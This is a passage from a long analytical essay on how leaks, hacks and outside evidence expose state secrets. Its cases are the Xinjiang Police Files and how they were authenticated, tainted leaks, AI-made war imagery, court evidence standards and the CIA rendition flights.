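| Xinjiang Police Files, 2022 | Hack | Every level, from a national minister to camp guards | Photographs of detainees, one county's detention rate, orders to shoot |

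The main document in the China Cables was a nine-page manual for the camps, dated November 2017 and approved by Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published it with 17 media partners. The manual required staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes during toilet breaks and keep people for at least a year. It applied to the whole region, whereas the walls and the orders for handcuffs that outsiders had already seen could have reflected the zeal of officials in individual counties.

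The China Cables also included four bulletins about the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people as suspicious. In one week of June 2017, the system produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 people to camps that week and formally arrested another 706. ICIJ's *About the China Cables investigation* says these figures cover only southern Xinjiang. A year at that pace would have put about 800,000 people in the camps, but the bulletins do not show how long the pace lasted.

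The Xinjiang Papers came from higher up. They contained 2014 speeches in which Xi called for "absolutely no mercy", and Chen's later order to round up everyone who should be rounded up. According to *The Xinjiang Papers*, an account of the leak, some local officials feared that the crackdown would worsen ethnic tensions and hurt the economy, and one county leader was jailed after quietly releasing thousands of detainees. He was Wang Yongzhi, the party chief of Yarkand county. His fall was already public because the party had put material about his "political errors" online for other officials to study, but the leak revealed that he had released detainees.

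The Karakax List is an unsigned, undated spreadsheet about 311 detained people from one county. It gives a reason for each internment and an argument for or against release. The most common reason was breaking the birth-control rules, and many people were interned simply because officials considered them "untrustworthy". The list shows how village officials decided whom to send away, which Xi's speeches could not have shown.

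Zenz collected the roughly 25,000 QQ Files from groups that local governments ran on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. The lists in the files, mostly from Yarkand, showed that most detainees were heads of households, their sons or other men. By February 2022, the files were the source for 7,972 of the 17,237 people whom a volunteer database listed as interned under Chen. The most likely contribution from insiders was carelessness about who could see the files.

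The Nankai Report called the camps a "drastic short-term measure" that was "absolutely necessary and effective". One of the academics who wrote it had been a senior official in the city of Tianjin, which makes this harder to dismiss as a stray opinion. The report has since disappeared from public view.

### The Xinjiang Police Files

The hacker who obtained the Police Files contacted Zenz unexpectedly and set no conditions except anonymity. The hacker had broken into police computers in two counties, Konasheher in the south and Tekes in the north, and decrypted some of the files. Konasheher is also called Shufu, the county where satellite images showed the new compound, but the archive ends in 2018, before construction there began. Zenz shared the files with 14 news organisations, which checked them and published their stories in May 2022.

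Spreadsheets from Konasheher held personal details of about 286,000 people, essentially the whole county. Zenz's team wrote a program to search 454 spreadsheets for signs of detention, such as the name of a camp or the length of a prison sentence. Of 184,803 adults from ethnic minorities, 23,447 had at least one such sign and 22,762 had at least two, which puts the share interned or imprisoned at 12.3 to 12.7 per cent. The program missed some detainees and wrongly flagged some other people. In his testimony to the US Congress, *The Chinese Communist Party (CCP)'s Policies in Xinjiang*, Zenz (2023) gave a slightly lower range of 12.1 to 12.5 per cent.

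The Konasheher records are the best evidence so far for the scale of the detentions, because they cover nearly everyone in one county. Zenz had earlier estimated that between 900,000 and 1.8 million people, or 7.7 to 15.4 per cent of the region's adults from Turkic minorities, had at some point been in the camps. Applying Konasheher's rate to the whole region would give about 1.4 to 1.5 million, but the rate may have been lower elsewhere, because repression was heavier in the south, where Konasheher is. The county's figure also includes people in ordinary prisons, whereas Zenz's estimate was for the camps.

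The archive also contained 5,074 photographs that police took of residents between January and July 2018. A photograph alone doesn't show that someone was detained, because the police were also collecting biometric data from much of the population. By matching ID numbers to the spreadsheets, Zenz confirmed that 2,884 of the people had been interned or imprisoned in 2017 or 2018. The youngest was 15 and the oldest 73. ICIJ reports that these people were already in detention when the police photographed them, but Zenz says this of only some of them. One woman, who was 21 and nursing a baby when the system flagged her, received a 16-year sentence for "gathering a crowd to disrupt the social order" and a similar offence.

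Other files described two camps in Konasheher that together held about 8,000 people. Guards had instructions to shoot dead anyone trying to escape who ignored a warning. When the police moved 505 detainees in October 2018, they planned to shackle and hood them all and cuff their hands behind their backs. According to a disciplinary report, a young guard switched off the cameras to hide a delivery of chicken. This set off an alarm at the headquarters that controlled every camp camera in the prefecture, and he spent three days in confinement.

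Some of the most striking photographs came from a detention centre in Tekes. One shows a young man shackled in a "tiger chair", a metal seat that Chinese police use for interrogations. According to the camera's timestamps, it was taken about four minutes after guards entered the room in what seems to have been a drill. The photograph is therefore good evidence of what guards practised, but not of a particular interrogation.

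### Why county police had the leaders' speeches

The archive also included speeches by some of China's most powerful officials. Konasheher's police had a scan of a classified speech that Zhao Kezhi, the national minister of public security, gave in Urumqi on 15 June 2018. Tekes's police had transcripts of two speeches by Chen.

County police had the speeches because they had to carry out the campaign. *The "Xinjiang Papers"* (Tobin, 2022) notes that most of the documents in the earlier leak had gone to every tier of government down to the county, and that officials at all levels study such texts. Commentaries by Hammond, Byler and Tobin describe a circular containing two of Chen's speeches that the regional party office sent to every county and to military regiments. Over time, speeches like these became training material for local officials. The day after Chen spoke by video link on 30 August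 2017, the police of Ili prefecture, which includes Tekes, issued a plan for carrying out his instructions. Wang's punishment gave local officials another reason to keep the exact words to hand.

Wide distribution makes a leaker hard to identify, because thousands of people have the same text. It also helps hackers, who need to get into only the least protected of the many computers that store the text. The Police Files included a complete copy of a classified central document from the Xinjiang Papers, so a county computer had held something that an insider took a great risk to leak.

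Zhao's speech filled a gap in the Xinjiang Papers. Zenz wrote in ChinaFile, an online magazine, that the papers had linked Xi to many parts of the crackdown but contained no direct statement by him about interning people in camps. In the speech, Zhao complained of overcrowding and said that Xi himself had ordered more staff, space and money for the region's detention facilities. This is a second-hand account of Xi's order, and Chinese officials routinely attribute policies to him. But a minister would have taken a serious risk by inventing a specific instruction from Xi in front of the officials who had to follow it.

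The speech is weaker evidence of how many people were detained. Zhao spoke of two million people "influenced" by separatist and pan-Turkic thinking, and of more than two million in the south influenced by religious extremism. Zenz takes this as support for his estimate of one to two million detainees, but Zhao never said the state had detained or would detain these people, and the two groups may overlap. Zenz also connects Zhao's promise of money for new detention centres with the building boom that satellites recorded in the second half of 2018. The funding may explain part of the boom, but BuzzFeed found that work on the largest new sites had begun in the spring, before Zhao spoke.

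The transcripts of Chen's remarks were franker than the formal documents because they came from recordings. In May 2017 he told officials that some detainees might not be "transformed" even after three or five years, and that they must not be let out. By the end of 2018, the government was publicly describing the camps as schools.

A hacker who breaks into local police computers can find only the secrets that leaders sent down to the police. The police in Tekes would have had no reason to keep a record of an argument in the Politburo or of advice that Xi rejected.

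### Which facts depended on insiders

Without insiders' help, outsiders established where the camps were, how fast they grew, and that they were built to stop people leaving. They also learned how some of the campaign's supporters defended it. Only insiders supplied the text of Xi's 2014 speeches, the regional manual, the number of people sent to the camps in one week, and the story of the official who let detainees go.

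The Police Files, like the Mexican army's emails, probably meet the looser standard but do not clearly meet the strict one.

The hack duplicated much of what the leakers had provided. The instructions for guards in Konasheher cover the same situations as the China Cables manual, from toilet breaks to family visits, and the spreadsheets, like the Karakax List, give reasons for detention. Without the leaks, the world would still have learned most of this, but two and a half years later. The hacked files would also have been harder to verify, because investigators checked them against the leaked ones.

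Even with the leaks and the hack, investigators still needed former detainees, who were prisoners rather than insiders but knew things that official papers left out. BuzzFeed interviewed 28 of them, who described torture, hunger and forced birth control. Leaked orders are excellent evidence of what officials wanted but much poorer evidence of what guards did. The manual required staff to let detainees phone their families every week and to "never allow abnormal deaths". Former detainees said that camps widely ignored the rule on phone calls, and one told an American commission that she had seen nine women die.

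### China's denials and the political response

China's official position changed most in October 2018, before any of the eight publications. Satellite images and witnesses had made the camps undeniable, and Governor Zakir acknowledged them as "professional vocational training institutions". China has kept to that description since. Its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" and said that trainees could go home regularly. In 2020 its consulate in New York called the detention of a million Uyghurs a "groundless lie". When reporters asked about the Police Files in 2022, the embassy in Washington praised Xinjiang's "social stability and harmony" and did not answer their specific questions.

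Other governments had taken their strongest measures before the Police Files appeared. The United States sanctioned Chen in 2020 and passed a law in 2021 to stop imports made with Uyghur forced labour. The European Union also sanctioned Chinese officials, and the American government and several others described the campaign as genocide. ICIJ attributes the sanctions to the revelations in general. Nobody can say precisely how much each kind of source contributed, because politicians had by then seen the satellite images, the leaks and the testimony. Beijing imposed its own sanctions in response, including on Zenz.

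The Police Files came out the week Michelle Bachelet, the UN's human rights chief, visited Xinjiang. Their photographs showed individual detainees, but the files had less visible effect on policy. In August 2022 her office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. That October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the subject.

It is also uncertain how much exposure helped the detainees. Some camps closed or lost their fences, and one of the two in Konasheher had done so by May 2019, six months before the first big leaks. But courts gave many detainees long prison sentences, and experts who spoke to ICIJ in 2022 saw little evidence that the camps as a whole had shut. Zhao's speech suggests another reason for the easing. In June 2018, before China admitted that the camps existed, he described a five-year plan to "stabilize" Xinjiang in 2017,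 bring "basic normalization" in the third year and end in 2021 with "comprehensive stability". Beijing replaced Chen in December 2021, as the five-year period ended.

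## How material from an unknown source is shown to be genuine

A reporter who knows a leaker can confirm where the person works, ask how they got the files and what they left out, and go back when something looks odd. An anonymous hacker may also answer questions, as the one who sent Zenz the Xinjiang Police Files did when he asked how the decryption had worked and why some photographs had wrong colours or missing parts. But investigators can't check those answers against the hacker's job or reputation, and with a video of unknown origin they have nobody to ask. They therefore authenticate such material mostly by examining it and comparing it with other evidence.

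### Tests of the files themselves

Genuine records from one office usually agree with one another, and making forged records agree takes effort. Each of the 5,074 police portraits in the archive of Xinjiang police files has a filename that contains an ID number and a time. Zenz matched 4,989 of the people pictured to entries in the archive's spreadsheets. Chinese ID numbers include the holder's date of birth and a digit that is even for women and odd for men, so his team sorted the photographs by age and sex and looked for faces that did not match. They found a few, including young children with an older adult's number. Zenz says official records from Xinjiang often contain more mistakes than that.

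He also viewed the portraits in timestamp order. Pictures from the same session showed the same wall marks, doors and posters. In a series of 40 photographs of women, the same minder stood by in the same clothes, wearing a training centre's name tag. A forger might have faked this consistency in a few pictures, but faking it in thousands would have been very hard with the tools available in 2022.

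The photographs from the detention centre in Tekes contain camera metadata. Those in Zenz's article all have the serial number of one Canon camera, and their file numbers fit their dates. The numbers rise from 3337 in September 2017 to 7742 the following February, then drop to 196 in August, as they would if the camera's counter had restarted after 9999. But free software can rewrite a photograph's metadata, and the 5,074 portraits from Konasheher have no camera metadata. Zenz suggests that later processing removed it, or that the police had connected the camera directly to a computer.

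Emails can offer much stronger evidence, because many mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM. The server computes a hash of the text and attachments, combines it with details such as the sender and date, and signs the result with a private key that only the server's operator should have. The operator publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify the signature. If somebody changes one word of the message, the verification fails. In 2016 the security researcher Robert Graham used this method to confirm emails that WikiLeaks had published from the account of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. A valid signature shows that the server sent the text, but not who wrote it or whether it was true. Ordinary spreadsheets, Word documents and photographs, which make up most of the Police Files, have no such signature.

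### Comparisons with outside evidence

Zenz compared documents about one of the Konasheher camps with satellite images from August 2018. A plan for preventing escapes divides the camp into four study areas, each with its own security perimeter, and a staff list assigns police to four floors in each building. The images show four large buildings, each with four storeys and a fenced yard. The match is some evidence that the documents are genuine, but a forger could have based them on the same images. Investigators at the German magazine *Der Spiegel* matched a photograph from inside the Tekes detention centre to a satellite image, down to two grey doors. This is better evidence, because a forger could not easily have made such a ground-level photograph from a satellite image.

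Zenz also searched outside the archive for the ID numbers of the people in the portraits, and found 209 of them. Of these, 195 were in the QQ Files, which he had collected himself. Nine were on government websites, three were in a database that a Chinese face-recognition company had left unsecured, and two were in the volunteers' database of Xinjiang's detainees. The value of the matches depends on who might have forged the files. An outside hoaxer probably did not have the QQ Files, so the 195 matches are good evidence against a hoax. A reader who suspects Zenz himself will count only the other 14, because he already had the QQ Files. Zenz argues that a forger would probably have used many more numbers that were already public.

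One of the two people in the volunteers' database is the young mother whom a court sentenced to 16 years. Both records describe a homemaker at house 103, group 6, whom the police detained in August 2017, but the villages differ. Someone who copied the public entry would have had little reason to change the village, so the difference suggests the records have separate origins.

The news organisations that received the files also contacted people named in them. VOA's *Leaked Xinjiang Files Are Not Just 'Lies and Rumors'* reports that the BBC dialled the numbers listed for more than 150 police officers and officials, and several answered and confirmed their names and jobs. Uyghurs abroad recognised missing relatives in the photographs. These are strong checks, but they cover only a sample, and *USA Today* acknowledged that the news organisations could not independently verify all the data and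 photographs. The officers who answered were insiders and may have broken a rule by confirming anything, so their indiscretion probably helped to authenticate the files.

### The dispute over the Police Files

Zenz acknowledges that someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could get around these methods by leaking false evidence built from public sources, which would then agree with those sources. He argues that the archive is too large for that and contains too much that was never public, such as pictures of police training and the inside of a command centre, and a complete copy of a classified document. He told DW that images are much harder to fake than documents, especially in such quantity. He wrote that arguably only the Chinese government could have produced such a data set.

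This makes it very unlikely that somebody invented the whole archive. It is less helpful for judging a single file, because a forger could have slipped one false order among thousands of genuine ones.

Patrick MacFarlane, an American lawyer, collected the critics' objections in the Libertarian Institute's *Credibility and the ‘Xinjiang Police Files’* (2022). Some concern Zenz, who works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. MacFarlane says that an earlier paper by Zenz put Xinjiang's share of contraceptive coils added in China at 80 per cent, when the true figure was 8.7 per cent. The two figures appear to measure different things, since Zenz subtracted removals from insertions and the lower figure counts only insertions. A researcher's politics and past mistakes are good reasons to check his work, but they are not evidence that a file is forged.

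Other objections concern the files' metadata, which in some published copies listed Zenz and a Uyghur activist who worked for an American defence contractor as having edited them. The foundation replied that people helping with review and translation had saved the files without changing their contents, and it replaced the copies with the originals. One file had a creation date of December 2021, which the foundation attributed to the decryption. The metadata of the same file also gave a print date of August 2018.

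Critics also noticed traditional Chinese characters, which offices in mainland China do not normally use. The foundation said a reader's computer might substitute its own font, but MacFarlane replied that the characters also seem to appear in file types where this could not happen. A blogger pointed to odd shapes behind some detainees' ears and suggested that a computer had generated the faces.

The names in the metadata do show that the files were handled carelessly. If the foundation had published a hash of each file on receiving it, anyone could have confirmed that the replacements were the originals. The shapes behind the ears might come from the same damage that left other pictures with wrong colours and misaligned parts, though that is only a guess about these photographs. Computer-generated faces would not explain why the same room and minder appear in picture after picture.

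The foundation also cited the peer review of Zenz's article. The journal told MacFarlane that two academic experts with access to the metadata had reviewed it. But reviewers mainly judge an author's argument and seldom repeat forensic tests, so their approval adds little evidence that the files are genuine. Outsiders cannot repeat all the tests because the foundation published only some of the files. Zenz withholds the spreadsheets with the most personal information, though he offers them to researchers on request.

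MacFarlane concedes that nobody can prove the documents are forgeries and that some appear authentic, but he thinks nobody can establish their authenticity with any certainty. That is too sceptical about the archive as a whole, given the evidence from photographs, phone calls and relatives, but it is a fair warning about any file that nobody has checked separately.

### How much several checks prove

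Investigators want several checks because each one a file passes raises the odds that it is genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine files pass a certain check 95 per cent of the time and forgeries pass it 20 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the file is genuine by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If the odds were even to begin with, passing three such independent checks raises them to 4.75³, or about 107 to 1. Better forgeries are a problem because they pass more often, which makes each pass weaker evidence.

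If AI lets forgeries pass 60 per cent of the time, each pass multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58, and three passes give odds of about 4 to 1. An investigator would need ten such checks to get back to roughly 100 to 1. The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who first thought the file ten times as likely to be forged as genuine would end at about 11 to 1 in favour of its being genuine in the first case, but would still think it probably forged in the second.

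A failed check can outweigh several passes. With the original numbers, genuine files fail 5 per cent of the time and forgeries 80 per cent, so one failure divides the odds that a file is genuine by 16. Critics therefore have good reason to look for a single anomaly. But an anomaly lowers the odds this much only if genuine files rarely contain it, and a translator's name often appears in the metadata of genuine files that a translator has opened.

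The multiplication also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that a forgery that has passed one is no more likely to pass the next. If a forger copies the details of a camp from a public construction tender, the forged document will agree with the tender, with a newspaper article based on the tender and with an academic paper that cites the article. Once it has passed the first of these checks, it is certain to pass the others, so the odds stay at 4.75 to 1 instead of rising to 107 to 1. Zenz's 195 matches with the QQ Files are likewise closer to one check than to 195 independent ones.

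### Tainted leaks

A forger can get past many checks by altering one document in a genuine archive. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) named this technique. On 7 October 2016 David Satter, an American journalist banned from Russia, typed his password into a fake Google page. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacktivist group, published several documents from his email.

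Only one of the documents showed signs of tampering, a report Satter had written about an investigative project at the American-funded Radio Liberty. His original listed 14 articles from the station, but the published version listed 24. Somebody had removed references to Radio Liberty and added articles from other outlets about corruption around President Putin, including work by Navalny. The changes made the report seem to describe a secret campaign to pay for such articles, and Russian state media presented it as evidence of a CIA plot.

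Most of the usual tests would have missed the changes. The documents published with the report were real, and so were almost all the articles added to it. CyberBerkut published the report as screenshots, which have none of the original file's metadata. Citizen Lab found the alterations by comparing the published version with the original, which Satter supplied.

In a similar case in 2015, CyberBerkut released altered documents from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker, that falsely showed it funding Navalny's anti-corruption group. The forger made small mistakes, such as putting a sum of money in a column for dates. *Foreign Policy* magazine identified the changes after the website DC Leaks released unaltered copies. Citizen Lab considered the evidence of Russian government sponsorship strong but circumstantial.

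Victims of a hack may have to publish more of their private papers to prove that a document has been altered. A person falsely named in somebody else's file may have no original to publish. But the target of a hack can also exploit doubt about which files are real. After hackers released files from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign in 2017, the campaign quickly said that some were fake. His staff later claimed that the campaign had probably planted some of the fakes itself to waste the hackers' time. A government that expected to be hacked could also plant fakes, then use them to cast doubt on everything the hackers published.

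### AI-made images from the Iran war

Fake satellite images existed before AI image generators, but AI has made them much easier to produce. The *New York Times* identified more than 110 AI-made images and videos in the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. *Der Spiegel*, whose investigators had helped authenticate the Police Files, was among the German publications that mistakenly printed AI-made pictures.

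The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper with links to the Iranian state, posted two satellite pictures that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first to a Google Earth image of an American naval base in Bahrain from February 2025, in which the vehicles were in the same positions. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026) pointed out that the second contained buildings that were missing from the first. A Google tool also detected a hidden watermark showing that Google's AI had made all or part of the second picture.

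Yet Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, though it differed in detail from the damage in the fake picture. Investigators therefore need to check separately whether a picture is genuine and whether the event it shows took place.

A watermark can reveal a fake only if the forger used a tool that adds one and nobody has removed it. Other detectors analyse a picture's appearance, and DW warns that they sometimes flag genuine images as fake. Comparison with a real image of the same place is usually more convincing, but is harder when satellite companies withhold their pictures, as they did during this war.

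### What courts require

A newspaper can publish a finding it considers well supported, but a criminal court usually needs proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The best-known guide to preparing online material for court is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the University of California, Berkeley. It explains that international criminal courts generally consider whether an item is relevant, how far it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact, and whether that value outweighs any unfairness to the accused. Even if judges admit the item, they may give it little weight.

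Under the Protocol, investigators collecting material for court should capture at least a web page's address, its source code and a dated image of the full page. Ideally, they also save any pictures, videos, metadata and relevant comments, and record who collected the material, when and from which computer. They compute a hash at the time of collection, keep an untouched copy as evidence and analyse other copies. The chain of custody records everyone who has held the material and what they did with it. The foundation would have avoided much of the argument about metadata if it had kept its translators' working copies apart from the originals.

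Investigators must then verify the source, the file and its content, and check that the three are consistent. The Protocol does not rule out a file because its author is unknown, since there are other ways to authenticate it. But it advises investigators to describe the earliest copy they find as the first copy *found* online, because people may have shared an earlier one privately. Hacked archives have a larger gap in their history, because a journalist can document custody only from the moment the files arrive. The court must rely on the hacker's account, if there is one, of what happened to them before. A court may also exclude evidence obtained by violating someone's privacy.

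According to Opinio Juris' *Old Doubts, New Doubts* (2024), an open-source investigator would probably have to testify about the method used. The defence could then question the investigator, who could speak only about the checks and not about the event itself.

Judges have limited experience with such evidence. Few trials so far have relied extensively on recordings from personal devices, according to McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026), who studied the views of judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC). Lawyers disagree about how well prepared the courts are. Quick (2026), in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC*, argues that the court has modernised how it collects evidence faster than how it authenticates it. Opinio Juris' *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt* (2025) argues that existing standards have gaps for evidence that AI has generated,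 altered or found. But Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, thinks that courts already have the tools to deal with AI-made fakes, according to Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026). She may be right about trials, where each side can call experts and cross-examine witnesses, but most disclosures never reach a trial.

### When officials call genuine evidence fake

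Convincing fakes also make genuine evidence easier to deny. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". Hamilton and Okeowo (2025) warn that synthetic media could make international courts less willing to accept genuine recordings. Such denials are already common online. During the Iran war, an account on X claimed that a *New York Times* photograph of huge crowds in Tehran was AI-generated, but PolitiFact reported that it was authentic.

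Officials made such denials before AI fakes were common. The FSB did so with Navalny's recording of Kudryavtsev, and Chinese diplomats did so with the China Cables. Authenticating the Police Files took months, according to VOA, but when a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether they had come from police servers, its spokesman, Wang Wenbin, dismissed them, speaking of "lies and rumors".

If an official would deny a genuine file as readily as a forged one, the denial does not change the odds that the file is genuine. A specific denial is more useful because other people can test it, as investigators did with Russia's claim about the billboard in the MH17 video. An admission that embarrasses the person making it is even better evidence. President López Obrador, for example, confirmed the illness described in the Mexican army's files.

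## Whether outside sources can replace insiders

A government with fewer employees, or more frightened ones, would have fewer leakers. That would matter less if satellites, data brokers and hackers could expose the same wrongdoing without them. The argument that they could rests on four premises:

1. Wrongdoing leaves traces that outsiders can reach.
2. Somebody will look for those traces.
3. The traces show who was responsible and why.
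4. The public, and institutions such as courts and parliaments, will believe the findings and act on them.

Outsiders can fully replace a leaker only when all four conditions hold. If each condition held for 80 per cent of secrets, independently of the others, all four would hold for about 41 per cent. But exposure can end a programme before anyone knows who approved it, so outsiders may be able to stop some abuses without establishing who was to blame.

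### Swire's case that secrets last less long

The strongest early case that outside sources can replace insiders is Peter Swire's 2015 article in Just Security, although Swire wrote it to argue that intelligence agencies should plan for exposure. He asked what would happen if important secrets often came out within months or a few years, and gave three causes for the change.

Cheap computing is one reason secrets are harder to keep. Intelligence agencies have long pieced together small clues about their targets, and Swire argued that sensors, searchable data and online crowds now let the public do the same to the agencies. The internet has also weakened editors' control over what gets published. The *New York Times* held back its story about warrantless wiretapping from before the 2004 election until December 2005, but WikiLeaks can publish without a newspaper's agreement. Of these changes,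 only the public's ability to piece together clues and work in online crowds helps outsiders discover secrets. Easier publishing spreads a secret faster once somebody has it, and that person is often an insider.

The second cause, the attitudes of technical staff, depends entirely on insiders. Nobody Swire met in the intelligence agencies called Edward Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader of a big Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would.

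The third cause is a change in how agencies spy, which has mixed effects. Cold War listening posts picked up Soviet signals from a distance and left nothing for the target to find. Agencies now break into phones and computers, and the owners' security staff may notice the intrusion, which helps outsiders. But agencies now spy through devices that ordinary citizens use, which gives employees a stronger motive to leak. Agencies also depend on more companies, many of which have no history of keeping state secrets.

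Perhaps half of Swire's argument would therefore still hold for a government with almost no potential leakers. His examples also come from secrets that got out, so they are poor evidence of how many did not. A reader of Bruce Schneier's security blog objected in 2015 that agencies and the people trying to expose them keep adapting to each other, so a period of easy exposure may only mean that agencies have been slow to adapt.

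### A secret legal opinion

In August 2002 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the rest of the government what the law allows, advised that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. The opinion made a great deal of abuse possible, but a few lawyers had written it for a small readership, and satellite images and phone records could not have revealed it. An outsider who knew how the CIA was treating prisoners might have guessed that some lawyer had approved, but could not have known the reasoning or who had signed the opinion.

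A leaked copy reached the *Washington Post* in June 2004, and the department withdrew the opinion that month. In 2005 its lawyers wrote new secret opinions that again permitted the CIA's methods. The public learned of them in 2007, after officials described them to the *New York Times*. The government released the texts in 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued for them. A lawsuit can force the government to release a document without a leaker's help, but the people suing first have to know roughly what to ask for.

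A hacker would not need to know that a document exists to find it. But hacking works best on documents that many offices hold, such as the leaders' speeches that county police in Xinjiang had to study. An opinion that only a few people need to read is harder to steal, because it can be kept on a few well-protected machines.

### A surveillance programme inside phone companies

From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) collected American phone records in bulk under secret court orders. The phone companies already kept these records for their own purposes, so sending the agency daily copies changed nothing customers could notice and left no spyware on their phones for researchers to find.

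Hints of the NSA's mass surveillance emerged before Snowden. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, disclosed company documents about a locked room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic for the agency. He had no access to government secrets, but he had worked in the building, which an ordinary outsider could not have entered. *USA Today* reported the same year, citing people with direct knowledge, that the NSA was collecting call records. Two of the companies the newspaper named denied supplying them in bulk, and officials could avoid saying more. As late as March 2013 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans.

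Courts and Congress needed an insider's document to act against the US government's bulk collection of phone records. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a case against another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that it affected them. That June, newspapers published the first document from Snowden's files, a court order requiring part of Verizon to hand over all its call records daily. The ACLU was a customer of the Verizon company named in the order, so it could show that the phone records programme affected it, which made a legal challenge possible. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress voted to end it a few weeks later.

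Outsiders can sometimes break into systems that hold government secrets. In 2024 hackers whom American officials linked to China broke into several US phone companies and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. They did not publish it, and neither did the intruders who took the American government's personnel records. The outsiders best able to obtain such secrets may be spies who do not want to make them public.

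### The CIA's prisoner flights

A secret prison should be easier for outsiders to find, because it needs a building, guards and a way to bring prisoners in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA seized terrorism suspects around the world. It flew some to its own secret prisons, known as black sites, and delivered others to governments such as Egypt's, whose interrogators used torture. It called these transfers renditions.

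#### What observers and flight records showed

In October 2001 masked men put a hooded Yemeni student on a private jet in a quiet corner of Karachi airport. According to TRT World's *How a Pakistani journalist exposed the CIA's most secretive operation*, an acquaintance described the scene to Masood Anwar, a local reporter. The jet's registration number, N379P, came from an airport fire official who had noted it down. Anwar printed the number on 26 October. Within hours, users of an American web forum identified the owner as Premier Executive Transport Services, and one compared it to Air America, an airline the CIA secretly owned during the Vietnam War.

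Hardly anyone followed this up for the next two years, even though an excellent trace was on a public website. Anwar's newspaper would not pay for more reporting. *Washington Post* reporters learned that the same jet had carried a prisoner out of Indonesia in January 2002, but they did not pursue the number. One of them later called it "a great lead and a dropped ball".

A Swedish television team came across Anwar's article in the winter of 2003–04. The reporters were investigating Sweden's expulsion of two Egyptians, and an official at the country's aviation authority had given them the same number. The British journalist Stephen Grey recounts in *Excerpt from Ghost Plane* (2006) how they phoned the jet's operator, pretending to be a Swedish agency that wanted to hire it. A woman told them the company leased it only to the US government. About 15 minutes later, Sweden's security police rang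 to ask who they were, because the Americans had been in touch.

Grey then set out to trace the jet's other journeys. Plane spotters had posted photographs and sightings, and hobbyists had intercepted the digital messages that aircraft send to the ground. Websites that used an official American data feed showed past flights, and the CIA had been slow to ask them to hide its aircraft. But the spotters mostly covered European airports, and the American feed left out flights that didn't begin or end in the United States, so a journey from Kabul to Cairo appeared in neither.

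Grey filled that gap with the help of an insider in the aviation industry, who faxed him air traffic control logs in September 2004. The logs showed N379P flying between Washington, Kabul, Cairo, Guantánamo and other places where the United States or its allies held prisoners. In January 2005 he received more logs, which covered a Boeing 737 numbered N313P. One of its flights, from Macedonia to Afghanistan in January 2004, matched the account of Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen who said that Macedonian agents had handed him to the CIA. A Spanish hobbyist had photographed the aircraft in Majorca the same day.

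The search for Maher Arar's flight relied less on insiders. American officials had deported Arar, a Canadian, in October 2002, and he ended up in a Syrian prison. He remembered flying from an airport near New York to Washington, then through Portland, Maine, and Rome. Grey searched public flight data for aircraft that had made those trips. Only one had flown more than one of the legs at times that matched Arar's account, although it had stopped at Bangor instead of Portland. Arar recognised the plane's seats in a photograph. He had been a prisoner, not an insider, so this finding meets the strict standard of needing no insiders. But Grey could not have run the search without a survivor who remembered the route. According to Time's *Inside the CIA's Secret Prisons Program*, online flight data helped to confirm about 20 of the 89 renditions that Grey described.

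He also looked for aircraft he did not yet know about. He collected more than 12,000 flight plans and used police software to pick out aircraft that could land at American military bases and that visited places such as Guantánamo, Kabul and Cairo. The search found about 20 new suspect aircraft. One carried the logo of the Boston Red Sox baseball team and had been in Cairo on the night of an alleged rendition from Milan. Its owner confirmed that the CIA sometimes hired it.

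*Washington Post* reporters found that the officers of Premier Executive shared five post office boxes with a total of 325 registered names. They checked 44 of the names and found none of the old addresses or phone numbers that real people usually have. AVweb's *Mystery G-V Disappears From Records* reported that the company and N379P disappeared from the American aircraft register within a week of the newspaper's story.

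#### What officials told reporters

None of this proved that the CIA ran its own prisons in Europe. Dana Priest revealed them in the *Washington Post* on 2 November 2005, relying on current and former intelligence officials and on diplomats from three continents. They told her that the network had operated at various times in eight countries, including Thailand and several Eastern European democracies. The CIA had sent more than 100 suspects into the system and held about 30 of them in the greatest secrecy. In Afghanistan, a young detainee had frozen to death after a CIA officer allegedly ordered guards to strip him and chain him to a concrete floor.

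Officials also told Priest how the government had made its decisions, which flight logs do not record. A small circle of lawyers and officials at the White House and the Justice Department had approved the prisons, and some CIA officers had been arguing for two years that the system could not last. In return, officials had some influence over the story. The *Post* agreed not to name the Eastern European countries after officials warned of terrorist retaliation and damage to other operations.

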